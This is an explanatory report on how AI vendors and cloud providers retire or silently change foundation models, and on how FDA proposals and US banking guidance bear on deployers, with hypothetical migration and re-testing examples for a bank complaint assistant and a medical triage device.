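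Deployers can also rent a vendor's model from a cloud company, which sets its own dates and may upgrade customers automatically. On 31 March 2026, Azure moved some customers from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, which it had not previously offered for that type of deployment. Customers can turn off automatic upgrades, but their product then stops working when the cloud company retires the old model. A cloud company may also change the model used in one of its own features. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that the default model in Memory Bank changed from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 29 June 2026.

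Finally, if a developer publishes a model's weights, a deployer can download them and run the model on its own computers. The model then changes only when the deployer changes it.

### Notice periods and recent retirements

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from many vendors through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, and *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers earlier ones.

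| Company | Minimum notice | Promise about a pinned version | Recent retirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; perhaps 2 weeks for previews | Service until the shutdown date | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026. GPT-4.1: 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement before a stated date, about a year after release | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 30 September to 30 November 2026. Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |
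| Google (Gemini API) | 2 weeks for previews and moving names; none stated for stable models | Stable models "usually don't change" | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 18 February to 1 June 2026. Gemini 3.7 Flash: rerouted on 8 October 2026 |
| Microsoft (Azure) | 60 days; 30 days for previews | Fixed weights, usually for 18 months | Two versions of GPT-4o: 31 March 2026 |
| AWS (Bedrock) | 6 months or 45 days for newer models; 6 months for earlier ones | At least 12 months on Bedrock for earlier models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 8 October 2026 to 8 April 2027 |

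OpenAI gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1, although its current policy is to give six for generally available models. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI does not say in its schedule whether that was the reason. Anthropic's notice has become much shorter. In late 2024, Anthropic promised in *Model Deprecations* to give six months' notice and guaranteed at least a year of availability. It gave about six months' notice for Claude Opus 3 in June 2025, but only 76 days for Claude Sonnet 3.5 that August.

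A cloud company may keep a model longer or retire it sooner than the vendor does. AWS will keep offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 until more than four months after Anthropic stopped. Microsoft scheduled GPT-4.1's retirement on Azure for 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's date. Smaller cloud companies may give much less notice. DigitalOcean normally emails customers 14 days before it retires a model.

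Vendors can also change published shutdown dates. Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed June 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in September 2026 Google told existing users that it would keep the model running until further notice. In between, the model briefly returned errors, months before its latest listed shutdown date. One user in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date* reported that their application was completely offline.

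### Why vendors retire old versions

Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new ones. A vendor must keep processors ready to run each version it offers, even if few customers use it. Google gave a similar reason for closing the Gemini 2.5 models to new users. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI also cited reliability, declining use and making it easier for developers to choose a model.

Safety can also be a reason to replace a model. Anthropic's "legacy" models no longer receive updates, so a deployer that stays on one may miss a fix for a newly discovered way to bypass its safeguards. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model at short notice if it finds a security or compliance problem. A long guaranteed notice period could then leave patients or customers exposed to a known fault.

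These are good reasons to retire models eventually, but they do not explain why 60 days should be enough. AWS's longer schedule for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a company can keep an old model available if someone pays for the capacity. For models it launched before September 2026, AWS lets vendors raise prices after the first three months of the notice period. According to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a technical blog, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens after those three months. Tokens are the word fragments vendors charge for. Suppose the bank's assistant handles 20,000 complaints a month, each with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At those prices the bank would pay $660 a month, probably far less than the staff cost of a rushed migration.

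### What a pinned version leaves open

Pinning a model version fixes its weights, but the vendor can still change the serving software and hardware, and either change can alter answers. Microsoft says its security patches do not affect outputs. An AWS blog post, reproduced in HKU SPACE's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock model lifecycle*, says active models receive "ongoing maintenance, updates, and bug fixes" but does not promise that these leave outputs unchanged. A bug fix that changes how the software reads a request could change the answer.

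Filters and default settings can also change without any change to the model's weights. Google Cloud tells customers to check whether their code relies on a default content filter that has changed. A stricter filter might make the triage assistant refuse to discuss an overdose, even though the model had not changed.

Vendors can also withdraw the tools around a model. On 30 November 2026, after almost six months' notice, OpenAI closed a service that stored customers' prompts and another that many customers used to test their products. A deployer that kept its only copy of an old test set in one of these services could have lost the ability to repeat its original validation.

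When the vendor retires the pinned version, several of these things can change at once. Gemini 3 Pro and later models do not use text recognition by default on scanned PDFs, which could matter to a bank that receives complaints by post. Many deployers set a "temperature" of zero to make answers less random. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* say that Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores this setting, and recent Claude models reject any value other than the default. A deployer that relied on temperature to keep its category labels consistent must find another method and test the new model.

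When OpenAI retires a model, it also retires the fine-tuned versions that deployers have trained further on their own examples. Microsoft keeps some fine-tuned models on Azure for longer, and its fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 retire on 14 October 2027, a year after the original model. Google Cloud customers cannot transfer their fine-tuning to a newer Gemini model, so they have to repeat it. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer with a fine-tuned model reported having no like-for-like replacement because newer models did not support the customer's way of using it.

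### How long a migration takes

Google Cloud's migration guide recommends seeking risk and compliance approval early, especially in healthcare and finance. The deployer then updates its code, repeats its original tests and refines its prompts until the new model performs at least as well as the old one. The deployer may also run both models side by side before switching. The guide gives no durations, so those below are illustrative and assume that each stage starts when the previous one ends.

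| Stage | Bank's complaint-handling assistant | Triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a successor | 7 days | 14 days |
| Update code and rewrite prompts | 14 days | 28 days |
| Retest, with staff or clinicians reviewing answers | 21 days | 56 days |
| Obtain internal approval | 14 days | 21 days |
| Obtain FDA clearance, if needed | Not applicable | 130 days |
| Run both versions side by side, then switch | 7 days | 14 days |
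| Total | 63 days | 133 days, or 263 with clearance |

The FDA took 130 days to clear the plan for Fibresolve, the lung-scan software. The agency has asked for views on vendors' changes to models, but for now the manufacturer would have to use the ordinary questions to decide whether a change needs a new 510(k).

Suppose both products used Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly from Anthropic, and both deployers started work when Anthropic announced the model's retirement on 30 September 2026. The model stopped working on 30 November. The bank would finish on 2 December, two days late. The manufacturer would finish on 10 February 2027 if it did not need clearance, and on 20 June if it did. It would have to suspend the product from 30 November until it finished, because it could not lawfully switch to a model that needed clearance before getting that clearance.

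If the manufacturer had rented the same model through AWS, it would have had until 8 April 2027 to migrate. That is enough time if the change doesn't need FDA clearance, but not if it does. Even without clearance, if a test failed and the manufacturer had to rewrite the prompts and retest once more, the migration would finish on 5 May, past the deadline.

Anthropic recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement and says it will not retire that model before 28 September 2027. A manufacturer that needed clearance could therefore have as little as 100 days between finishing its migration to Sonnet 5.5 and losing access to it.

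Deployers can start preparing for a model's retirement before it is announced. Anthropic publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, and Microsoft sets a retirement date at launch. However, there may not yet be a suitable successor to test. Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because an earlier choice might no longer be the best one when customers have to move. In the forum thread *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a Google customer asked which model to move to when the newer ones were still previews.

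### What deployers can do about it

The most direct remedy is a contract that guarantees enough notice for the whole migration. A vendor's ordinary terms may offer much less notice than its published policies. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause that lets AWS change or discontinue any Bedrock model "at any time with notice", without a minimum period. A deployer could also ask for notice of changes to filters and serving software, and for the right to audit the vendor's records of those changes. A large bank may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small device manufacturer probably can't. Even a good contract is likely to exempt urgent security fixes.

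Some customers can buy more time. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to run a model after its shutdown date, and AWS allows customers to make private arrangements with a vendor. The deployer then pays for the old model while it tests the new one. On AWS, it also needs to keep using the old model, because AWS may withdraw access to a retiring model after 15 days without use. A bank that switched early and kept the old version as an unused backup could lose it.

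Running the same test every day can reveal changes that the vendor did not announce. Suppose the bank sends the same 200 past complaints to its pinned model each day, and the model normally labels 95% of them correctly. The bank investigates if the model makes 20 or more errors instead of the usual 10 or so. If errors are independent, this threshold would produce a false alarm about once a year. If accuracy fell to 90%, the bank would probably notice within a few days. A fall to 94% would take about eight weeks to detect on average, so the test is useful only for finding large changes. The requests are cheap, but the bank needs staff to label the complaints, keep the set relevant and investigate alarms. It should also store the set outside the vendor's systems.

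A second supplier protects against sudden outages as well as retirements, but the deployer has to write prompts for two models, test both and repeat the work whenever either one changes. For the triage assistant, the manufacturer may also need FDA clearance for both versions. Supporting two models could roughly double the cost of validation, which is hard to justify unless an interruption would cause serious harm.

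Open weights are the only remedy that lets the deployer decide when to migrate. But the deployer must then buy or rent processors, hire people to run them and deal with security problems that a vendor would otherwise handle. Renting an open model from a cloud company avoids much of that work, but the cloud company then decides when to retire the model. On 21 July 2026, Google Cloud gave three months' notice that it would stop hosting 16 open models. Its customers could move the same weights to another host, though they would need to check that the new serving software gave equivalent results.

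## What has the FDA proposed for vendor-initiated model changes?

The FDA has no specific rule for a device whose vendor changes the foundation model. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper the agency published on 18 August 2026, raises the problem and asks for advice. It contains 26 questions, and comments closed on 19 October. The paper is not draft or final guidance. The FDA says it proposes no policy change and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. For now, manufacturers must apply the ordinary rules on changed devices.

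Formal policy could take years. Many companies had expected draft guidance rather than a discussion paper, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's earlier work on change-control plans for AI also began with a discussion paper, in 2019, and the final guidance did not follow until December 2024. But Covington also notes that the agency authorised the first of these plans in 2020, so the FDA may settle some questions about generative AI through individual clearances before it issues any guidance.

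### Testing the original device

The FDA's ideas about change control build on the tests a device passes before sale, and those tests would depend on the device's risk. The agency is considering a grid that would rate risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how much harm a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that one of the FDA's high-risk examples is advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the risk.

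Covington points out that the FDA does not say how much testing or monitoring each part of the grid would require. A manufacturer therefore cannot yet use the grid to work out how closely to examine a model update.

The tests are based partly on how doctors qualify. In benchmarking, the manufacturer runs the device through a large set of prepared cases and scores it against criteria chosen in advance. The FDA lists ten areas to choose from, such as recognising emergencies, staying within the device's scope and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. Clinical confirmation then checks the device under more realistic conditions. This can be a full clinical study or a shadow deployment, in which the software runs during normal care but staff don't see its outputs.

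The FDA would test the finished device as patients or staff will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". A vendor's own scores for a new model would therefore not replace the manufacturer's tests.

### Testing again after a change

The original test results would become the baseline for later versions. After a change to the model, prompts, retrieval sources or filters, the manufacturer would re-benchmark the device by testing the same capabilities again and comparing the results with this baseline.

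The FDA also suggests re-benchmarking at regular intervals. This could matter because the FDA's quality regulation requires new verification after release when the design changes, but a generative device's performance can drift without any distinct change (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). A vendor's unannounced update would cause a similar problem, because the manufacturer would have no design change on file to trigger verification.

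The FDA has not decided how much control it wants over these changes. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options range from recording the change in the manufacturer's quality system to obtaining FDA authorisation before it takes effect. The examples in the table are illustrative, since the FDA has not assigned particular changes to any option.

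| Option | What the manufacturer would do | When the FDA could see the results | Example for the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal record | Assess the change, test as needed and document the decision | At an inspection | The vendor patches its serving software |
| PCCP | Run the authorised tests and release the new version if it passes | At an inspection | The vendor replaces the model with its next release |
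| Prior authorisation | Submit the results and wait | Before anyone uses the new version | The manufacturer switches to another vendor's model |

Question 22 in the paper is which changes manufacturers should be able to handle within their own quality systems. The answer matters a great deal for foundation models because, under the existing rule on software changes, a manufacturer must submit a change it expected to be significant even if the test results are good. Manufacturers could avoid a submission by re-benchmarking only if the FDA let good results count towards handling the change internally.

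A PCCP could cover a vendor's model change, but the plan has to describe each change in advance. The FDA acknowledges that changes to generative AI may be hard to specify. One of Innolitics' consultants told an FDA advisory committee in 2024 that a plan was like "getting your tests pre-approved". On that view, a plan could cover any replacement model that passed those tests. However, the FDA's current guidance calls for a limited number of specific changes. Approving only the tests would also mean relying on them to catch faults that nobody anticipated when writing them.

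In Question 24, the FDA asks industry how manufacturers should detect and evaluate a vendor's changes, and mentions contracts and technical controls. A contract can require notice, but only the vendor knows whether it has disclosed everything, and it may leave out a change that its engineers consider too small to matter. Repeated testing does not depend on the vendor's honesty or judgement, but it finds only problems that affect the test cases. Innolitics raised much the same problem with the FDA in October 2024, when it asked whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change by a cloud vendor.

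A manufacturer that detects a change may still have to suspend its product while it tests the new model, if the vendor has already replaced the old one.

Re-benchmarking can mislead if something other than the device has changed. The FDA warns that public test questions may end up in a model's training data. If that happened between two releases, the new model could score higher without being better at triage. The agency also discusses using a language model to grade answers, if the grader is independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. If the grader's vendor updates it between tests, the manufacturer would need to regrade the old device's saved answers with the new grader before comparing the two versions.

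Lenz raises a more basic problem. The FDA wants pass marks set in advance but does not discuss how manufacturers should write the design requirements those marks are based on. If no requirement limits how often the triage assistant may send routine cases to emergency care, rerunning the benchmark can show that the rate has risen but not whether the new rate is acceptable.

### A confidential file on the vendor's model

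Manufacturers often cannot get the information they need about a vendor's model. To address this, the FDA has suggested a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File, which would use an existing programme that lets suppliers send confidential information directly to the agency. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that this is similar to how a gel capsule maker can show its formula to the FDA without revealing it to a drug company.

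According to Hall Render, the file could include:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
- supported uses, known limitations and ways the model fails
- results on health care tests, including results for different groups of patients
- safety filters, commitments about updates and the availability of audit logs.

With the vendor's permission, a manufacturer could refer to the file in its own marketing submission. FDA reviewers could then read the file without the vendor having to show it to the manufacturer. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to prove that its device was safe and effective.

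For change control, the most useful part would be the vendor's commitment to give notice of updates, but the FDA has not proposed a minimum notice period or a penalty for breaking the commitment. If the vendor retrains its model on different medical texts and updates its confidential file, the manufacturer may not be able to read the details, so it won't know which extra tests to run. The FDA's reviewers could read them, but if the manufacturer handles the change internally, the reviewers will have no submission to compare with the file.

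Vendors may not want to file. In Question 25, the FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Preparing one would take work, and committing to give notice could delay updates for a vendor's other customers. Medical devices are probably a small part of most large vendors' business. But one file could serve many manufacturers, and Innolitics thinks it could help a vendor stand out. Standing out this way seems more likely for a company that specialises in medical models than for one whose general-purpose model is already in demand.

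### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after sale. Monitoring could include regular re-benchmarking, checks for drift, and reviews of real output samples by independent clinicians. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work, though someone would have to evaluate those systems too.

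Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale measures one version in one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company before it has earned anything. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted and continues for as long as the device is in use. The consultancy sells help with both kinds of evidence, but its point about versions is good, because if a vendor retires a model after a year, a study of the original device tested a model that the device no longer uses.

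The main argument against the trade is that patients would use the device while its risks were less certain. If the triage assistant classifies a heart attack as routine, another hospital may discover the mistake days later, or the manufacturer may never learn of it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the focus on monitoring but thought current standards were too loose. She considers vendors responsible for keeping their products working well, which she said is "not always happening". Kayla Cristales, a lawyer, told the publication that she expected the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates.

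It is also unclear whether the FDA would follow through. Lenz notes that existing guidance already lets data collected after sale fill some gaps in the evidence, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She adds that the ideas for control after sale may need new legal powers. Still, a recent FDA pilot called TEMPO goes further in one respect, by exempting participating companies from premarket authorisation requirements while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

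The case for monitoring is strongest for vendor changes, because no study before sale can test a model that has not been built. But monitoring should be added without reducing the original tests, because if the FDA accepted a small or poorly chosen set, later re-benchmarking would have a weak baseline.

### What commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Much of the disagreement is about who should be responsible for a device's performance. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible because they are best equipped to evaluate the tools they make. That argument is convincing when the choice is between a software company and a clinic, but less so when a manufacturer has built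 its device on another company's model and knows little about how that model has changed.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) drew on feedback from device manufacturers and foundation model providers among its members. It supports the idea of a risk grid but wants clearer criteria and no abrupt jumps in what the FDA requires. If the grid determined how the agency handled updates, a small disagreement over how "directive" a device is could decide whether each new model needed prior authorisation. The Chamber also prefers tests of specific clinical tasks to broad claims of competence. Such tests would suit re-benchmarking because a manufacturer could see which task had got worse.

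However, its members' interests in vendor changes differ. Manufacturers benefit from long notice and detailed disclosure, while model providers would bear most of the cost.

Device companies have generally resisted new duties. After the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices in real use, MedTech Dive reported that patients called for stronger reporting, medical groups said reporting was the manufacturers' job, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the lobby group AdvaMed had taken a similar position on generative AI, whereas the American College of Radiology thought the FDA needed to update its routes to market. The existing rules make the manufacturer responsible for the whole device but give it no right to learn about a vendor's update.

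Some companies already using this technology are more relaxed about the FDA's plans. The chief executive of Aidoc, which makes software for reading medical scans, told MedTech Dive that guidance on generative AI would be helpful but not critical. The chief executive of UpDoc, which makes software for people with diabetes, praised the discussion paper and said that without FDA leadership, companies could face a patchwork of rules.

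### Foundation and language models in cleared devices

Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive after the paper came out that the agency had not. But UpDoc describes its product as the first FDA-cleared platform of its kind with language models that talk to patients, according to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026).

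FDA records largely explain the disagreement. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, cleared on 23 December 2025. UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their medication. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* explains that the FDA's summary describes one service that talks with the patient and another that handles the clinical work. Health care providers set the glucose targets and dosing instructions, and the software calculates insulin doses from them.

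In 2024, the FDA used the term "GenAI-enabled device" for a device in which generative AI is "integral". The government spokesperson's answer makes sense if the FDA sees UpDoc's language model as an interface to a dose calculator. It is probably most accurate to say that the FDA has cleared a device that contains a language model, but has not authorised one in which a generative model makes the medical recommendation.

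UpDoc's design limits but does not eliminate the harm a model update can do. If a patient says their blood glucose is "one fifteen", meaning 115, and a new model records it as 150, the calculator could apply the doctor's instructions perfectly and still give the wrong dose. The conversation therefore needs retesting even if the dosing rules stay the same.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* shows that UpDoc included a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in the application for its original device, and the FDA cleared both. UpDoc can replace the language model without a new 510(k) if the plan covers that change.

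Aidoc, by contrast, develops its own foundation model, CARE, and so controls when the model changes. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026) found two Aidoc products for flagging urgent findings on CT scans, cleared in January and February 2026, that the FDA's summaries describe as "foundation model-based". If Aidoc retrains CARE, the ordinary 510(k) rule applies to both products unless an authorised plan covers the change. Qure.ai, another company with an X-ray reader, disclosed in a 510(k) cleared in January 2026 that it had replaced the part of its model that first processes the image.

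These records are a poor guide to which devices depend on a foundation model. Innolitics listed 14 possible cases, but only the two Aidoc summaries used the term. It inferred eight of the others from press releases, research papers and what the products could do. At least one of those eight looks doubtful, because the cleared version of Paige Prostate is older than the company's foundation model. If a vendor found a serious fault in a widely used model, hospitals could not rely on the public summaries to identify which of their devices used that model.

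### Applying the proposals to the triage assistant

The triage assistant would probably be near the high-risk corner of the FDA's grid, because it directs a nurse towards an action and a patient could die if it underestimates an emergency. The nurse's review is a safeguard, but it would do little if the software failed to ask the patient about chest pain.

Suppose the vendor announces that it will retire the pinned version, and the manufacturer tests the proposed replacement on the same 1,200 cases it used before launch, 400 of which are emergencies. All figures in this example are hypothetical.

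| Test | Limit set before launch | Original device | With the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | At most 3% | 8 of 400 (2.0%) | 6 of 400 (1.5%) |
| Emergencies missed when the patient's spelling is poor | At most 5% | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 3 of 80 (3.8%) |
| Other cases sent to emergency care | At most 12% | 72 of 800 (9.0%) | 124 of 800 (15.5%) |
| Refusals to continue | At most 1% | 4 of 1,200 (0.3%) | 9 of 1,200 (0.8%) |

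The new model misses fewer emergencies overall, but it fails because it recommends emergency care for too many other patients. In a group of clinics with 5,000 non-emergency cases a month, the rise of 6.5 percentage points would mean about 325 more unnecessary recommendations each month. The FDA treats this kind of error as a safety problem too. The manufacturer could rewrite the prompt to make the software less cautious, but would then have to repeat all four tests, because the software might miss more emergencies with the new prompt.

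Even if the next attempt passed, the manufacturer would probably need a new 510(k) under the current rules, since a different model could significantly affect clinical performance. Under the FDA's ideas, a PCCP might allow the change based on the new results, but only if the original plan covered a replacement model from this vendor. The FDA has not said whether it would accept such a broad description.

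A master file could help FDA reviewers understand the new model, and a commitment to give notice could help with timing, but sixty days' notice would be much too short for this product's migration.

If the vendor replaced the model without warning, the manufacturer would have to detect the change through its own tests. Running them nightly might reveal the rise in emergency recommendations by the next morning. Unless the vendor could restore the old model, the clinics would need enough nurses to assess patients without the software until the manufacturer had a version that passed the tests.

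## What applies to generative AI in US banks?

US banks that use generative AI must obey the same laws as before, but the federal banking agencies have not written binding rules for the technology itself. Footnote 3 of their main guidance on models, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving." The OCC (2026) repeated this wording when it announced the new guidance. Agentic AI takes actions itself, such as moving money or updating a customer's record.

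Under the next sentence of the footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool that the guidance does not cover. The agencies therefore still expect a bank to control its complaint-handling assistant, but they don't describe how. *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the software vendor Roval AI, expected most coverage to skip that sentence of the footnote.

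Suppose a bank sorts complaints using a vendor's statistical model that estimates the probability of fraud. SR 26-2, including its section on vendors, would probably apply to that model. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the principles of that section apply even if the vendor won't supply the information a bank asks for. If the bank then replaced the statistical model with a language model, the guidance would no longer cover the tool, although its new outputs would be harder to test. The practical loss is smaller than it sounds, because the agencies do not enforce SR 26-2.

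In April 2026, the OCC also said that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". It would cover model risk, especially banks' use of generative and agentic AI. By early December, the agencies did not appear to have issued it. The request would not create any duties, but regulators could learn from the answers how much notice vendors give banks and how banks test a new version.

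### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November, the OCC issued a supervisory framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and cites Executive Order 14434 for the change. The term therefore includes a basic fraud-detection model and does not imply that a machine surpasses people.

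The OCC explains in a footnote that SR 26-2's principles apply to systems that are neither generative nor agentic, which makes the new framework "more applicable" to generative and agentic systems. The framework covers sixteen components in ten pages, followed by an illustrative method for rating risk and a glossary. The OCC prepared the document with AI assistance, and a person reviewed and approved it.

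Several components deal with changes. The table draws on a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

| Component | What a bank may do |
|---|---|
| Purpose and permitted use | After a material change, document again what the system may do, which data it can reach and when a person must review its work |
| Risk classification | Reassess the use when a material change occurs |
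| Model risk | Adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its work to the rate of change, the variability of outputs and reliance on third-party or continuously updated models |
| Privacy | Revisit its analysis when the model, provider, data or purpose changes |
| Performance monitoring | Set measures and thresholds that suit the expected variability and rate of change; watch for rare, harmful events as well as average performance |
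| Testing | Choose how widely, strictly, often and independently to test according to how much the use matters |
| Operational resilience | For more consequential uses, test how it would detect a failure, suspend the system and carry on without it |
| Reporting | Include significant changes in internal reports |

The monitoring component is the most useful for detecting behavioural regressions because it covers more than average performance. The wording on model risk is less helpful because, like the wording on changes in SR 26-2, it lets a bank treat frequent updates as a reason for either more testing or less.

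The OCC groups vendor risk with testing and internal audit. This group concerns evidence that a bank's controls still work, so an examiner could reasonably ask what evidence the bank has gathered since its vendor last changed the model. But the framework cannot require vendors to announce model changes, because it does not set enforceable requirements even for banks.

A system's risk rating may depend less on its technical sophistication than on what could go wrong, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, the complaint-handling assistant could get one rating for labeling complaints and another for drafting replies. An employee edits only the replies, so a new model that labels complaints badly could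 do more harm than one that writes clumsy replies.

The framework has very little legal force. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. If a bank switched to a new model without reassessing it, an examiner could ask why, but could not require a correction just because the bank had ignored the framework. Under the rule on "unsafe or unsound" practices that took effect two days earlier, the lapse would probably lead only to an observation, which the bank need not act on. Most banks will probably still read the framework closely, since it indicates what examiners may ask.

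### State examiners and third-party guidance

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). These banks have state charters, so the OCC does not supervise them. In September 2026, the state agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI. The FDIC or the Federal Reserve also supervises each state-chartered bank, so a bank could have to explain the same model update to two sets of examiners with different questions.

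For a bank that uses a supplier's model, the broadest federal guidance is the agencies' 2023 text on third-party relationships. It covers business arrangements in general and doesn't exclude generative AI, but it isn't binding either. The agencies recommend practices for each stage of a relationship: planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination. They suggest, for example, that a contract could require notice of significant operational changes at the supplier.

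The stages only partly fit the retirement of a model. The termination stage covers the end of a relationship with a supplier, but a vendor that retires one version usually wants to keep the customer. The bank's supplier and contract stay the same, but its product now depends on a model it has not tested, so it would need to treat the replacement as a reason for new due diligence.

On 11 September 2026, the agencies proposed replacing the 2023 guidance, saying they wanted to move away from "overly broad, process-driven approaches", according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal still recommends practices for each stage and focuses more on material financial risks and breaches of law. Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities.

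The 2023 guidance stays in place until the agencies finish the new one. They have extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, as Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports. Banks that want notice of model changes could still ask the agencies to mention it in the final text.

### What examiners are asking

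Examiners began asking about AI before a framework existed. In June, PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that regulators had started to ask about it in routine examinations (*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). The questions concern governance, vendor risk and kill switches, which shut a system down quickly, according to Tolomia (*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, 2026). By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, six people familiar with the matter told Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026).

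These reports show that a bank should have answers ready, but they don't show which answers would satisfy an examiner. A question about vendor risk could lead to a discussion of model updates or cover only the vendor's finances. Kill switches mainly help with sudden, obvious failures. If a new version slowly sends more fraud complaints to the wrong team, someone has to notice the problem before the bank can decide to switch that version off.

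### A vendor retires the complaint-handling assistant's model

Suppose the vendor gives the bank 60 days' notice that it will retire the pinned version. The bank finds a replacement and runs it on 2,000 past complaints, including 100 that reported unauthorised payments. All figures are hypothetical.

| Result | Old version | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints labelled correctly | 1,880 of 2,000 (94%) | 1,920 of 2,000 (96%) |
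| Unauthorised payments flagged | 97 of 100 | 91 of 100 |

The replacement is better overall but misses three times as many complaints about unauthorised payments. If the bank receives 20,000 complaints a month and 5% concern such payments, missed complaints of this type would rise from about 30 to 90 a month. With only 100 test cases, part of the difference could be chance, so the bank would do well to test more before deciding.

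None of the federal guidance requires the bank to run this test or sets a pass mark for it. But Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, generally gives a bank ten business days to investigate an error that a consumer reports, or up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the account. The time runs from when the bank receives the report, so the bank could miss the deadline if its software puts the report in the wrong queue. The employee who edits the reply may catch some of the mistakes, but only if they open the case in time.

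A model change could cause other breaches. If the new version's drafts wrongly state that a fee is non-refundable and staff send them unchecked, the bank could be deceiving its customers. If the model drafts less generous replies to borrowers whose English suggests they come from abroad, the bank could face a claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction.

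| What the bank does | Status |
|---|---|
| Investigates disputed payments on time, and treats customers honestly and without unlawful discrimination | Required by law, whichever model it uses |
| Operates in a safe and sound manner | Required by law, though examiners now need evidence of material financial harm or risk |
| Chooses suitable controls for the assistant | Expected under footnote 3 |
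| Monitors the vendor and plans for the loss of the service | Expected under the 2023 third-party guidance |
| Reassesses the risk after a material change | Suggested in the OCC framework, for examiners to consider |
| Obtains a minimum notice period from the vendor | Left to the bank, though the 2023 guidance suggests asking for notice of significant changes |
| Tests the replacement on old complaints before switching | Left to the bank |
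| Decides how many missed fraud complaints are too many | Left to the bank |
| Tells a regulator about the new model | Left to the bank, unless an examiner asks |

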